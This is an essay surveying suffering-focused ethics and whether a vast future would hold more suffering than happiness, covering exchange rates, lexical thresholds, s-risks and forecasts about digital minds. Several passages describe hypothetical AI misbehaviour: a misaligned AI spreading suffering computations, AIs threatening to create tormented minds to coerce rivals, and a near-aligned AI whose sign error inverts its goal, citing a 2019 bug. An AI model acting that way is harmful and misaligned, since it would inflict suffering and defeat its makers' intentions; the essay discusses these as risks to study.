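# Suffering-focused ethics and the value of a vast future

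## What suffering-focused views claim, and how population size enters

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give top priority to preventing suffering, especially severe suffering. They differ on much else, including whether happiness has any value of its own. Since about 2011, several writers in this tradition have written about the far future, and some have concluded that a very large future could contain more bad than good, which conflicts with most thinking about human extinction.

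The usual case for preventing extinction starts from the amount of future life that would be lost. According to Rendall, the philosopher Derek Parfit thought a nuclear war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent of people. The most obvious reason is that it would prevent all the good lives that could have followed. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding 2020) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the accessible universe could sustain at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. On that figure, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million adds 10²⁸ expected years of life. Nearly all of those years depend on space colonisation, the spread of humans, their descendants or their machines beyond Earth. Digital minds, which run on computers and might be able to feel, could make the number far higher.

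Suffering-focused writers accept this arithmetic and apply it to misery as well. Vinding imagines a population of 10³² in which 99.999999 percent of people live extremely happy lives and the rest are in extreme suffering. Those suffering would number 10²⁴, more than a hundred trillion times the number of humans now alive.

The best-known early statement is Brian Tomasik's online essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), which argues that space colonisation would more likely raise total suffering than lower it, even with humans in control. Tomasik also coined the name "suffering-focused ethics". The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group whose main concern is preventing suffering on a vast scale, hosts the essay on its website. Vinding, a former classical utilitarian, wrote the book-length defence of the moral premise, which is distributed by a separate organisation, the Center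 for Reducing Suffering.

### The members of the family

*Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) says that views can be suffering-focused to different degrees, and it includes views based on duties and virtues as well as views that consider only consequences. But for questions about population size, how a view weighs happiness against suffering matters most.

Negative utilitarianism, the starkest suffering-focused view, holds that we should minimise total suffering and that happiness has no independent weight. In a strict version that Knutsson and Vinding spell out, an act is right if and only if no other available act would result in a smaller sum of ill-being. On this view, a happy life has value only if it reduces suffering, for instance because the person helps others.

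On a milder view, happiness counts, but less than suffering. The exchange rate, k, is the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering of equal intensity. Classical utilitarianism is a symmetric view, with k = 1. Someone who sets k at 10 or 1,000 still thinks that enough happiness can outweigh suffering, but requires much more of it.

On a lexical view, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. In the strictest form, we compare two outcomes first by how much of the worst kind of suffering each contains, and consider happiness only if they tie. Vinding sets the threshold for such suffering by intensity alone, at suffering so unbearable that the sufferer cannot consent to it. Jamie Mayerfeld, a political scientist who wrote an earlier book on the subject, also counts duration.

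Other suffering-focused views hold that adding happy beings adds little value. They include the Asymmetry, the position that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. The philosopher Jan Narveson put it this way: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* points out that the Asymmetry does not rank the relief of suffering above the happiness of people who already exist, so a person can hold it and still be a classical utilitarian about everyone now alive. But a vast future would consist almost entirely of beings who do not yet exist, and for them the Asymmetry leads to much the same priorities as other suffering-focused views.

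### Suffering risks, extinction risks and lottery tickets

An extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out, whatever happens afterwards. An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is the risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. The term "existential risk" does not distinguish the two, since Bostrom defined it to cover both the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and any permanent, drastic loss of its potential.

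In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor use an example to distinguish s-risks from existential risks. Suppose a future already holds 10³⁵ happy individuals, and some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Humanity survives with its potential nearly intact, because the happy outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one. Yet the unhappy are about a quadrillion times as numerous as the people alive today, so the possibility of such an event is an s-risk but an existential risk only in the weakest sense. Conversely, a pandemic that killed every human would cause extinction without cosmic suffering. A misaligned AI, a powerful system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could cause both. It might wipe out humanity and then spread through space, running computations that suffer.

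Althaus and Gloor compare efforts to prevent extinction to buying lottery tickets over the distribution of possible futures. A tiny portion of the tickets lead to a future that almost anyone would call utopia. Others lead to vast happiness with some serious suffering, and the bad ones lead to unprecedented suffering. The lottery becomes less attractive as a buyer gives more weight to suffering.

Let H be the expected happiness and S the expected suffering if humanity survives. If k units of happiness offset one unit of suffering, the future is worth H − kS. An effort that raises the chance of survival and changes nothing else therefore does good only if H/S is greater than k.

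The ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering can differ greatly from the ratio in a typical future. Suppose nine futures in ten hold 1 unit of happiness and 2 of suffering, while the tenth holds 1,000 and 10. The expected totals are 100.9 and 2.8, a ratio of about 36. Nine futures in ten are bad even on a view that weighs happiness and suffering equally, but anyone who needs fewer than 36 units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering should still accept the gamble. Althaus and Gloor suspect that the real distribution is similar. They think expected happiness exceeds expected suffering when extreme forms of each count equally, but that most of this happiness is in a few unlikely scenarios, which makes the median future less likely to be positive.

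The condition assumes that a universe without humans has zero value. But if wild animals go on suffering after us, or some other civilisation colonises space in our place, that universe has a value V, probably below zero, and the test becomes whether H − kS exceeds V.

### One population under three rules

A small example shows how size enters each kind of view. Take N beings whose feelings are all equally intense, 99 percent of them happy and 1 percent suffering. If each being contributes one unit, the population is worth

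N(0.99 − 0.01k).

Population size, N, multiplies the whole bracket, so it can't change the sign of the total. The sign changes at k = 99 whatever the population. A larger population only increases the size of the total, so a thousandfold increase makes the outcome a thousand times better at k = 1 and a thousand times worse at k = 200. Anyone who holds a fixed exchange rate and expects fixed proportions should therefore judge whether the future is good by arguing about the rate and the proportions, not the number of future beings.

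A fixed rate can also justify more suffering than someone who accepts it may expect. In Vinding's population of 10³², happy lives outnumber tormented ones by about a hundred million to one. Even someone who sets k at a million must call that future very good, despite its 10²⁴ tormented lives. Vinding takes this as a reason to ask whether anything could justify suffering on such a scale.

Under a lexical view, no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering past the threshold. If the 1 percent suffer that much, the future is bad at any size and gets worse as it grows, since every extra hundred beings include one more victim. Raising the happy share to 99.999999 percent would not make it good. If all of the suffering falls short of the threshold, happiness can be weighed against it in the ordinary way, but a larger population is still more likely to include someone who suffers past the threshold.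 If each being has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of suffering that much, a population of a million would very probably include no such being, while a population of ten billion would almost certainly include at least one.

The remaining version returns to k = 1 but caps the total value of happiness at 1,000 units, while suffering adds up without limit. A population of 1,000 is worth 990 − 10 = 980, just as on the symmetric view. A population of 1,000,000 contains 990,000 units of happiness, which count for only 1,000, and 10,000 units of suffering, which count in full, so it is worth 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000. The proportions and the exchange rate are the same for both populations, so growth alone has made the total negative.

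| Number of beings | k = 1 | k = 200 | k = 1, happiness capped at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 980 | −1,010 | 980 |
| 100,000 | 98,000 | −101,000 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 980,000 | −1,010,000 | −9,000 |

If a smaller share of people suffer, the capped total still becomes negative, but at a larger population. With one sufferer in ten billion, this happens once the population passes 10¹³, far below the populations Althaus and Gloor have in mind. Vinding concludes that, on such a view, the larger we expect the future to be, the stronger the case for concentrating on suffering. A ceiling also works rather like a lexical threshold, except that it applies to total suffering. Once that total exceeds 1,000 units, no further happiness can make up for it, even if each sufferer's pain is mild.

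Philosophers disagree about whether a ceiling on happiness alone is defensible. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) considered views of this type as a way to avoid concluding that a large enough number of lives barely worth living would be better than many excellent ones. Each extra good life might add less value than the last, so that the total approaches a limit, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one. Parfit firmly held that the badness of extra suffering does not shrink in this way. He counted this against the whole approach, because he also thought we could not plausibly apply the limit only to good lives. He offered little argument for that last claim, and he granted in the same passage that happiness and suffering differ in some respects. Vinding, who defends the one-sided limit, cites earlier work in which Parfit found diminishing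 value more plausible for happiness than for suffering. Knutsson and Vinding go further and find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake, which amounts to a ceiling of zero and makes the example worth −0.01N at every size.

### Four claims to keep apart

People who discuss these views often conflate four claims: that the future will contain more suffering, that it will be net negative, that extinction would be better, and that someone should bring extinction about. A person can accept any of the first three and reject the next.

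Tomasik's estimate about space colonisation covers only the total amount of suffering and explicitly leaves out happiness, so it does not show whether the future would be good or bad overall. When the population in the example grows from a thousand to a million, suffering rises a thousandfold, and on the symmetric view so does the net value. A future is net negative if it contains more bad than good by a stated exchange rate, so calling it that requires an estimate of its happiness and a rule for weighing happiness against suffering.

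To conclude from this that extinction would be better, one also needs a view of what would happen instead. A future worth −9,000 is still better than an alternative that looks lifeless but turns out to be worth −12,000. How the ending comes about also matters. Knutsson and Vinding note that a person can deny that anything is positively good and still hold that destruction is bad for those it destroys, or that the act of destroying is bad in itself. Such a person could rank destruction well below an outcome in which beings end suffering peacefully and voluntarily.

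Anyone who claims that someone should bring about extinction must also believe that we may kill for the sake of a better outcome, and be confident that the attempt would work. Many suffering-focused writers deny that we may kill for this reason. Mayerfeld thinks that no amount of bliss can justify allowing the lifelong torture of one being, yet Vinding reports that he is sure it would be wrong to seek the end of sentient life, even painlessly. The philosopher Clark Wolf argues that a duty not to kill could override the duty to relieve suffering.

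A strict negative utilitarian has no independent duty of that kind, so for them the matter depends on the facts. Vinding acknowledges that, on the stricter views the book defends, it would be right in some hypothetical case to press a button that ended all sentient life, if the only alternative were for life to continue with its extreme suffering. But no such button exists, and Vinding argues that any real attempt would probably increase extreme suffering, in part by leaving a less stable, less cooperative and less compassionate world.

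## Whether happiness can outweigh severe suffering

The stricter suffering-focused views depend on the claim that no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering. Without that claim, enough happiness could justify any torment a future contained. Vinding bases one argument for the claim on what sufferers can accept and another on what extreme suffering is like.

### The argument from consent

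We usually accept that a pleasure is worth some suffering if the person who has both thinks so. This test fails in the worst cases, where people's answers can be incompatible. Someone in agony may judge that no pleasure could make up for it, while someone in ecstasy may judge that their joy would make up for any suffering. Vinding proposes that we side with whoever is worst off. On this view, preventing suffering comes before everything else if the sufferer cannot consent to it, even when trying their hardest, and thinks that no good could outweigh it, even if this lasts only a moment. Animals cannot make these judgements, so Vinding considers whether their suffering is about as intense.

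The main example is Dax Cowart, a pilot who was severely burned over two thirds of his skin in a propane explosion in 1973, when he was 25. Doctors treated him for 14 months against his will, and he tried several times to end his life. He later earned a law degree, married and called himself happy, yet he still wished he had been left to die. Vinding says that accepting the principle amounts to refusing to tell people like Cowart that they are wrong.

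Cowart's case is unusually strong because he held to his judgement through years of good life. The principle doesn't require such persistence, and it gives the same priority to someone who finds a moment unbearable and later decides that it was worth it. It is not obvious why the later judgement should count for less, since that person has known both the suffering and what came after. Vinding's best answer is that memory softens pain, so people looking back from comfort no longer know how bad the suffering was.

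Cowart was also weighing suffering and happiness within his own life, whereas in a vast future most of the happiness would go to people other than those who suffer. Vinding appeals here to Parfit's principle that benefits to people who are already well off cannot compensate for burdens on someone else. Parfit called this "clearly true", although he also came to think that other people's good lives could compensate for some bad ones. Vinding points out that Parfit never explained how both could be right.

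Vinding thinks the objection that seems most forceful at first is that the suffering might save the person you love most. He responds by making the loved one the sufferer, and asks whether you would keep them alive if it meant agony that they would rather die than continue to feel. Vinding would choose a painless death for them. Many people will agree, but some will think of the decades of life that might follow, and the example doesn't show that they are mistaken.

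The other argument treats the priority of extreme suffering as a moral fact. Its premises are that suffering is bad in itself and ought not to occur, whoever feels it, and that extreme suffering matters more than anything else. To support the second premise, Vinding imagines two rooms. In one, the greatest scientists who will ever live make discoveries that have no practical use. In the other, a person burns alive for as long as the research continues. Nearly everyone would stop the research, but that shows only that agony outweighs knowledge of no practical use. Vinding accepts that arguments can lend the premises only limited support and that the real evidence is the experience itself. But a person who learns from being in agony how bad it is can't also learn from it how much happiness other people would feel, or whether any amount would outweigh the agony.

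### A chain of small steps

The best-known argument against lexical views connects terrible suffering to mild discomfort through many small changes. *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) gives a version that starts with someone burning at 500°C for a day. Burning at 490°C for ten days seems worse, and 480°C for a hundred days seems worse again. After 45 such steps, the person spends 10⁴⁵ days at 50°C, which is uncomfortably hot. If every step makes things worse, then enough discomfort is worse than a day of burning, and the lexical view is false.

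Vinding replies that the example confuses temperature with experience. Anyone kept at 50°C for that long would soon feel far more than discomfort, so someone who holds a lexical view can agree that the long ordeal is worse. They deny only that separate moments of mere discomfort could ever add up to something worse than unbearable pain. This answers the example, but a critic can restate the argument using feelings instead of temperatures, with each feeling in the chain slightly less intense than the last and felt by ten times as many people.

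Defenders can answer this new chain by saying that one of its steps isn't small. A spring pulls harder the further we stretch it, until it snaps, and Vinding suggests that suffering may likewise become different in kind when the sufferer loses the ability to consent. That is a guess about how minds work, supported mostly by analogy. Defenders can instead say that there is no sharp break, because bearable suffering shades gradually into unbearable suffering. In that case neighbouring states may be neither better nor worse than each other, even though the ends of the chain are clearly unequal. This position is coherent, but it requires giving up the assumption that we can always rank two outcomes.

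The blog post *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* uses the same idea to make another objection to lexical views. Suppose we can spare either one person whose suffering is just past the threshold or a billion people whose suffering is just short of it. On a lexical view, we should let the billion suffer, however many more people we added to them, even though nobody would be any happier as a result. A lexical view could avoid this by letting lesser suffering add up until the total crosses the threshold. But then, once the total is close enough, one more small pain, such as stepping on a Lego brick, would matter more than any amount of joy.

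A defender of lexical views responded in the comments that suffering "just short" of extreme would feel very different from extreme suffering. Suffering could grow milder at every step and still remain extreme, just as someone who starts at 1 and subtracts a third, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh, and so on, never gets down to 0.2. This reply works only if there is such a gap in experience. Vinding instead accepts the uncomfortable result that a split second of unbearable suffering is worse than any duration of bearable suffering. Vinding adds that the choice hardly ever arises in practice, because any large amount of intense suffering will almost certainly include some that is unbearable, but this doesn't make the result easier to believe.

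Some utilitarians accept the chain's conclusion, as the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) does in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*. Vinding expects many people to find this conclusion harder to believe than a lexical threshold. Adding up specks and torture also assumes that we can measure both on one scale that is valid across people, which is controversial.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

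Symmetric views have their own implausible result, which philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who simply adds up happiness and suffering must prefer a world where ten billion people live in torment to one where ten billion people all flourish, provided the first world also contains a large enough number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

Suppose a flourishing life is worth 100 units, a tormented life −100 and a barely good life 1. The flourishing world is then worth a trillion units. The other world needs a trillion barely good lives to offset the torment and another trillion to match the flourishing world, so its total is higher once it has more than two trillion.

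Weighing suffering more heavily does not avoid this if the exchange rate is fixed, however high it is. It changes only the number of barely good lives required. At an exchange rate of k, that number is a trillion times (1 + k), or about 10¹⁵ if k is 1,000 and about 10¹⁸ if k is a million. Both are tiny compared with the 10³² people in Vinding's imagined future.

A lexical view avoids the conclusion if the torment is past the view's threshold. A ceiling on the value of happiness, like the one in the earlier example, also avoids it once enough people are in torment. Holding that barely good lives add nothing helps less, because enough flourishing lives would still outweigh the torment.

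### Mogensen's five premises

So far, this section has compared one implausible result with another. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) instead derives a lexical view from five premises that each look reasonable. The premises apply to whole lives, not to moments. A "tortured" life is one of extreme misery, and I will call a life that is almost but not quite worth living "slightly bad".

- Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is as good as the other.
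- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Separability: adding the same people to two populations never changes which is better.
- Denial of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
- Always outweighable: whatever good lives we add to the world, adding enough bad lives with them makes things worse overall, even if each bad life is only slightly bad.

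The proof starts by supposing that one tortured life is no worse than some number of slightly bad lives, say a thousand. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would then be no worse than two thousand slightly bad ones, three no worse than three thousand, and so on for any number of tortured lives. That contradicts the denial of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

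However many wonderful lives a world contains, enough slightly bad lives would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives together, so it also outweighs the wonderful lives.

Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion, and most of the paper examines what we would have to give up to avoid it. Giving up completeness doesn't help much, because the other four premises still imply that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. If that number is ten billion, and we expect 10²⁸ future people, one tortured life in every 10¹⁸ is enough to reach it. Mogensen cannot take giving up transitivity seriously. Without separability, whether it is good to create someone could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Vinding's ceiling on happiness has this problem, since the value of an extra happy life depends on how much happiness there already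 is.

Another option is to accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which says that ten billion lives of unbroken agony would be better than a large enough number of slightly bad lives. Anyone who adds up welfare at a fixed exchange rate already accepts this. An independent reason to accept it is that the premise that rules it out is itself lexical, and Mogensen cites the philosopher Michael Huemer's objection that lexical views become absurd when outcomes are uncertain. If no amount of happiness can outweigh torment, it is hard to see how it could outweigh even a minute increase in the risk of torment, which almost any choice might cause. Ignoring minute risks would help, but in a vast population a minute risk to each person makes some victims almost certain.

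The remaining option is to reject the premise that enough slightly bad lives can always outweigh good ones. Mogensen describes a theory that scores each life on two scales, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and another for trivial pleasures and pains. Deep goods take precedence, and a slightly bad life scores zero for them, so no number of such lives can outweigh one that scores well. The drawback is that anyone who accepts this theory must approve of any number of lives not worth living for the sake of some excellent ones. But philosophers have discussed this premise much less than the others, and Mogensen thinks the argument may be a reason to reconsider it.

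Defenders of lexical views often appeal to *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, Ursula K. Le Guin's story about a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Mogensen thinks readers object to using the child as a means to other people's happiness. When he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and rescuing her would require destroying a happy city that had no part in her misery, he no longer feels that the city must be sacrificed. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* replies that the child's misery is mild compared with the worst suffering, and that destroying a city may be bad for other reasons. Both points are fair, but they also weaken the story as evidence for a lexical view.

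### Utopia, the void and the end of the world

Mogensen thinks the most serious drawback of the lexical conclusion is that it appears to support extinction. The worry goes back to R. N. Smart, who pointed out in 1958 that negative utilitarianism would require us to end all sentient life painlessly if we could. Many philosophers have thought this enough to refute the theory.

Vinding reports Simon Knutsson's reply to Smart's case, which is that classical utilitarianism would also require us to kill everyone if we could replace them with sufficiently happier beings. Vinding adds a harsher case, in which pressing a button tortures everyone alive for years and then creates a new world with enough pleasure to compensate. If these cases don't refute classical utilitarianism, Smart's case should not refute negative utilitarianism.

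That is a good reply to a classical utilitarian, but not to someone who rejects both theories. The parallel is also imperfect, because classical utilitarians would destroy a happy world only to get a better one, whereas a strict negative utilitarian would prefer an empty world to a blissful one that contained one mild headache.

This is why some critics begin with the simpler claim that a utopia is plainly better than an empty void. This is a strong objection to strict negative utilitarianism, and to the view that nothing is positively good, on which even a perfect utopia is no better than the void. A lexical view that gives some value to happiness prefers the void only if someone in the utopia suffers past the threshold, so the objection does not apply to it when nobody does.

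Defenders of the stricter views question the intuition itself. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), Vinding recalls once believing that the absence of sentience was tragic, and attributes this partly to a wish for consistency. The Center also suggests that when people picture an empty world, they may be reacting to the deaths that would bring it about. It recommends starting from a world in which nobody exists and asking whether to create anyone. Even then, many people would create a utopia if they were sure that no one in it would suffer. They are much less sure about creating one that has victims, which is the case on which lexical and symmetric views disagree.

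### How far to trust these intuitions

Critics can offer reasons why severe suffering would seem impossible to outweigh even if happiness can outweigh it. An animal can, within seconds, lose all its chances of reproducing but can gain them only slowly, so evolution may have made pain harder to ignore than pleasure. People are also bad at imagining large numbers. A trillion happy lives feel much like a million, while one person in agony is easy to picture.

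Vinding argues that both explanations also give us reason to think we underrate suffering. Evolution would also have given us what the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls an existence bias, a tendency to favour continued life almost no matter what it involves. And people are more eager to help ten out of twenty than ten out of a hundred, which suggests that we would care too little about an enormous number of victims if they were a small share of the population. Vinding would add that if evolution did make pain worse than pleasure is good, then pain really is worse, and we are right to judge it so.

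That last point supports a high exchange rate, but not an infinite one. Our difficulty imagining large numbers casts doubt on the Very Repugnant Conclusion as an objection to symmetric views, since we cannot picture two trillion barely good lives. It casts equal doubt on the feeling that no number of headaches could be as bad as torture. It casts less doubt on Cowart's judgement about his own life, because that judgement doesn't depend on imagining a crowd.

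Vinding cites a survey of more than 14,000 people by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. More participants chose minimising suffering as the ideal goal of a future civilisation than chose any other goal, including maximising positive experiences. This makes it hard to dismiss a special concern for suffering as eccentric, though it does not show that the concern is justified. People who weigh happiness and suffering equally could give the same answer if they thought that suffering can be more intense than happiness or is easier to bring about, and Vinding acknowledges both possibilities. The question also did not cover how much happiness would make up for a given amount of suffering, or whether any amount could.

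## Whether a larger future would contain more suffering than happiness

Judging the value of a vast future requires an estimate of how much happiness and suffering it would contain, whatever exchange rate one accepts between the two. Nobody has observed such a future, so suffering-focused writers start by asking what mechanisms could produce suffering on a scale far beyond Earth's.

### Suffering as a by-product

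Several of these mechanisms could cause suffering without anyone wanting it. Colonists might make other planets habitable and stock them with wildlife, or launch capsules of microbes to start life around distant stars. Many animals produce large numbers of young that die in pain soon after birth. DiGiovanni reasons that each living planet would, on average, repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history, and that people who value untouched nature might consider that suffering justified. Tomasik takes the danger seriously but suspects that digital intelligence will arrive first, because making a planet habitable would take at least thousands of years, while human-level digital intelligence should take a few hundred at most and doesn't need habitable planets.

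A civilisation with enough computing power could simulate animals instead of breeding them. To predict what other civilisations it might meet, it could simulate the evolution of life on many kinds of planet, and more faithful simulations would give better forecasts. If the simulated creatures can feel, a faithful simulation includes their hunger and disease, and removing these would take effort and might make the forecast less accurate. Tomasik adds that an AI planning for war might simulate many battles in enough detail that the soldiers suffer. All this assumes that a mind running on a computer can feel anything, which philosophers dispute.

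Suffering might also arise in the programs that make up an AI system. Tomasik uses the term "suffering subroutines" for component programs, such as ones that learn from reward and punishment, that resemble the pain processes in our brains closely enough to count as suffering. If such programs were useful, an advanced AI could run astronomical numbers of them. DiGiovanni compares the forced work of digital minds with slavery, in which most owners did not aim to cause suffering but tolerated it because the labour was cheap. Much depends on how hard it is to build minds that work well without suffering, an engineering problem that nobody has solved. If it turns out to be easy, a little concern for digital minds would prevent most of the harm, but if it is expensive, many owners will not bother.

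### Suffering on purpose

Two powerful AI systems might compete for the same resources when only one of them cares about suffering. The other could threaten to create billions of tormented minds unless its rival gives way. Both would do better to strike a deal, but that is also true of most wars, and DiGiovanni expects the known causes of conflict between rational opponents to affect AIs as well. However, Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, points out that nobody has to carry out a threat that works, and adds that agents could deter threats by committing in advance never to give in.

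Cruelty by people in power is less speculative, because there are many historical examples. Psychologists have found that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism tend to occur together. DiGiovanni infers that people who enjoy causing pain may also be unusually manipulative and keen on power. Advanced technology might allow such a ruler to stay in power forever. Revenge could do as much damage as sadism, since many people who would never hurt anyone at random believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires. Although the correlation between the traits has been measured, any estimate of how likely someone with these traits is to control a large part of space is a guess.

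An AI that is almost aligned with human values could be worse than one that is badly misaligned. Most goals that an AI might acquire by accident have nothing to do with suffering. But if its makers have tried to teach it to reduce suffering, its decisions already depend heavily on suffering, and a small error could make it increase suffering instead. DiGiovanni cites a 2019 incident at OpenAI, in which a bug led a language model to maximise the outputs that people rated poorly when its developers had meant to minimise them. The stakes were low, and we can't infer from the incident whether such an error could get through the testing of a far more powerful system. But it does suggest that partial progress on alignment could make this danger worse.

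### Do unlikely routes add up?

These scenarios are all speculative. There is no direct evidence of suffering on a cosmic scale, and DiGiovanni acknowledges that most intelligent agents will have other aims. Althaus and Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, reply that the scenarios do not all have to come true. If six independent scenarios each had a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one would occur would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. Psychologists have found that people underestimate such combined chances, sometimes rating "A or B" as less likely than A alone.

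The 5 percent is only an illustration, and the real routes are not independent. If computers cannot feel, that rules out simulations, subroutines and threats to torture digital minds as routes. Because of shared conditions like this, the chance that at least one route comes true is lower than the simple calculation implies.

A bigger weakness is that happiness could also arise by accident in many ways. Althaus and Gloor admit that an indifferent AI might run "happy subroutines" as well as suffering ones. They answer that anyone who gives at least somewhat more weight to suffering should still expect more harm than good from such futures. But this answer again relies on the moral premise that suffering matters more. If accidental happiness and suffering are equally common and intense, they cancel out on a view that weighs them equally, however many ways each could arise.

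Tomasik estimates that if humans or their descendants colonise space, there is about a 70 percent chance that this will cause more suffering than it prevents. The estimate leaves out happiness, which Tomasik agrees would plausibly increase as well, so it is not the probability that the future is net negative. It also doesn't account for any compromises that people with different values might reach.

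The 70 percent estimate rests mainly on an argument about energy. Life on planets captures a tiny fraction of the energy stars radiate, and a civilisation that harvested more could run vastly more minds. Even if colonists rescued every suffering animal they found, total suffering would rise unless the new minds hardly ever suffered. This argument is plausible, but it equally implies that total happiness would rise. The estimate is a personal judgement that isn't based on a model or data set.

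Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering at a symmetric exchange rate, though not necessarily in the median future, and they think the ratio is plausibly well above one. They reject a ratio of a million to one, which some prominent members of the effective altruism movement had suggested to them privately. They argue that such an extreme ratio would need enormous evidence, and that the many considerations nobody has thought of should move any estimate closer to one to one. Someone with an exchange rate of 1,000, for example, would welcome a future with a ratio of a million to one but reject one with a ratio of 100.

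### Extrapolating from the present

Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a detailed case for optimism in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They first imagine that humanity spreads through space much as it is today, along with its farmed and wild animals. Some of their inputs are measurements or rough counts. In nearly every country, most people say in surveys that they are very or rather happy. For each living human there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, and between a hundred million and ten billion insects and spiders. Other inputs are judgements, such as the view that most farmed animals, and perhaps wild animals on the whole, have lives not worth living.

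Brauner and Grosse-Holz's total for these lives depends on how much weight they give each creature's welfare. In their model, the total is positive if beings are weighted by their number of neurons, and negative if they are weighted by the square root of that number. If a human has a million times as many neurons as some insect, using the square root makes one human count as much as a thousand of these insects rather than a million, so unhappy insects can more easily outweigh happy people.

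No experiment can show which weighting is right. Whether the total is positive or negative also depends on several assumptions in which the two have little confidence, including the future ratio of insects to humans and the chance that people will eventually improve the lives of wild animals. The model also leaves out digital minds, which could outnumber all the beings it includes. It therefore provides very little evidence about whether a future in space would be good.

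### What future agents will want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely more on an argument about preferences. They compare what future agents will want with what we would want after long reflection. Future agents might share our values, or they might want things we consider neutral, such as a universe filled with paperclips. They might also want exactly what we abhor, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this is much less likely, because very few of the vast number of possible goals are the precise opposite of ours. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, has nothing against happy people. If powerful agents get what they want, the future should therefore contain more of what we value than of what we abhor.

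Demand for cheap meat has led factory farms to inflict suffering on an enormous scale, though hardly anyone wants chickens to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects like this could outweigh the good that people intend. But they point out that, with the same resources, minds built to be happy would produce far more happiness than minds built to do a job would produce suffering. The happiness created by a few altruists could then outweigh the suffering caused by many indifferent people.

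Suppose that each unit of resources produces 1 unit of suffering when used for working minds and 100 units of happiness when used for minds built for bliss. If suffering and happiness count equally, happiness outweighs suffering once about 1 percent of resources goes to bliss. If a unit of suffering counts as much as 100 units of happiness, it takes half. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that their argument has limits of this kind. They conclude that space colonisation is good in expectation on most views that judge outcomes by welfare, but not on those that give much more weight to suffering. They add that most futures don't have to be good for this to hold, as long as the good ones are good enough to outweigh the bad ones. Althaus and Gloor expect much the same pattern, so the two pairs disagree less about the facts than a reader might expect from their conclusions.

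### Whether suffering is simpler than happiness

One reply is that good outcomes are harder to produce. DiGiovanni suggests that a truly good future needs many conditions to hold at once, while a massive increase in suffering needs few. Althaus and Gloor use a similar idea to explain why accidents would tend to be bad. They imagine a mind that forms by chance, feels intense happiness for a few seconds and vanishes. Many people would not much care whether it existed, because its joy is not part of a life and fulfils no one's wishes, but a few seconds of agony in the same mind would still seem bad.

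The strength of this argument depends on what makes a life good. If only happiness does, a blissful mind needs no friends or achievements, and it isn't obvious why bliss should be harder to create than agony. The argument is much stronger for someone who thinks a good life also requires knowledge, freedom and real relationships. They could think that a galaxy of contented minds that lack these things contains little value to weigh against even a modest amount of suffering.

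Competition between groups might make things worse. Groups that want to expand will end up with more of the universe than groups that hold back, so the dominant values may be those that spread life, whether or not the new lives go well. Tomasik thinks the human urge to create more life already puts suffering-focused values on the losing side. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply, following the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that competition favours patience more than selfishness, because a patient altruist can gather resources first and do good later. Altruists may well be able to compete with selfish rivals this way, but an altruist who believes that more life is always better could still add to the suffering.

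Anthis lists six broad arguments for a good future, six for a bad one and eleven that could go either way. Much of the evidence fits both predictions. Factory farming, for example, looks like an accident because nobody set out to hurt animals, but it also looks like a choice because people could end it and don't. Anthis also asks whether the beings who can suffer will have the power to protect themselves. If they do, they can leave bad situations or bargain their way out, but they will have nothing to bargain with if most of them are small digital minds under someone else's control.

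Anthis then gave each argument a subjective score, counting a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering as equal, and tried several ways of combining the scores. The result was highly negative about 30 percent of the time, weakly negative 40 percent, weakly positive 30 percent, and almost never highly positive. These percentages reflect how the answer varies with the method of combining scores, not the probability that the future will be bad. Anthis is still more pessimistic than Althaus and Gloor about the balance of happiness and suffering, without giving suffering any extra weight, which suggests that the factual disagreement does not simply follow from the moral one.

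### Forecasts about digital minds

Whether a larger future would contain more suffering than happiness depends largely on how many digital minds there will be and how they will fare. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. The median estimates were a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 50 percent chance that one will exist by 2050.

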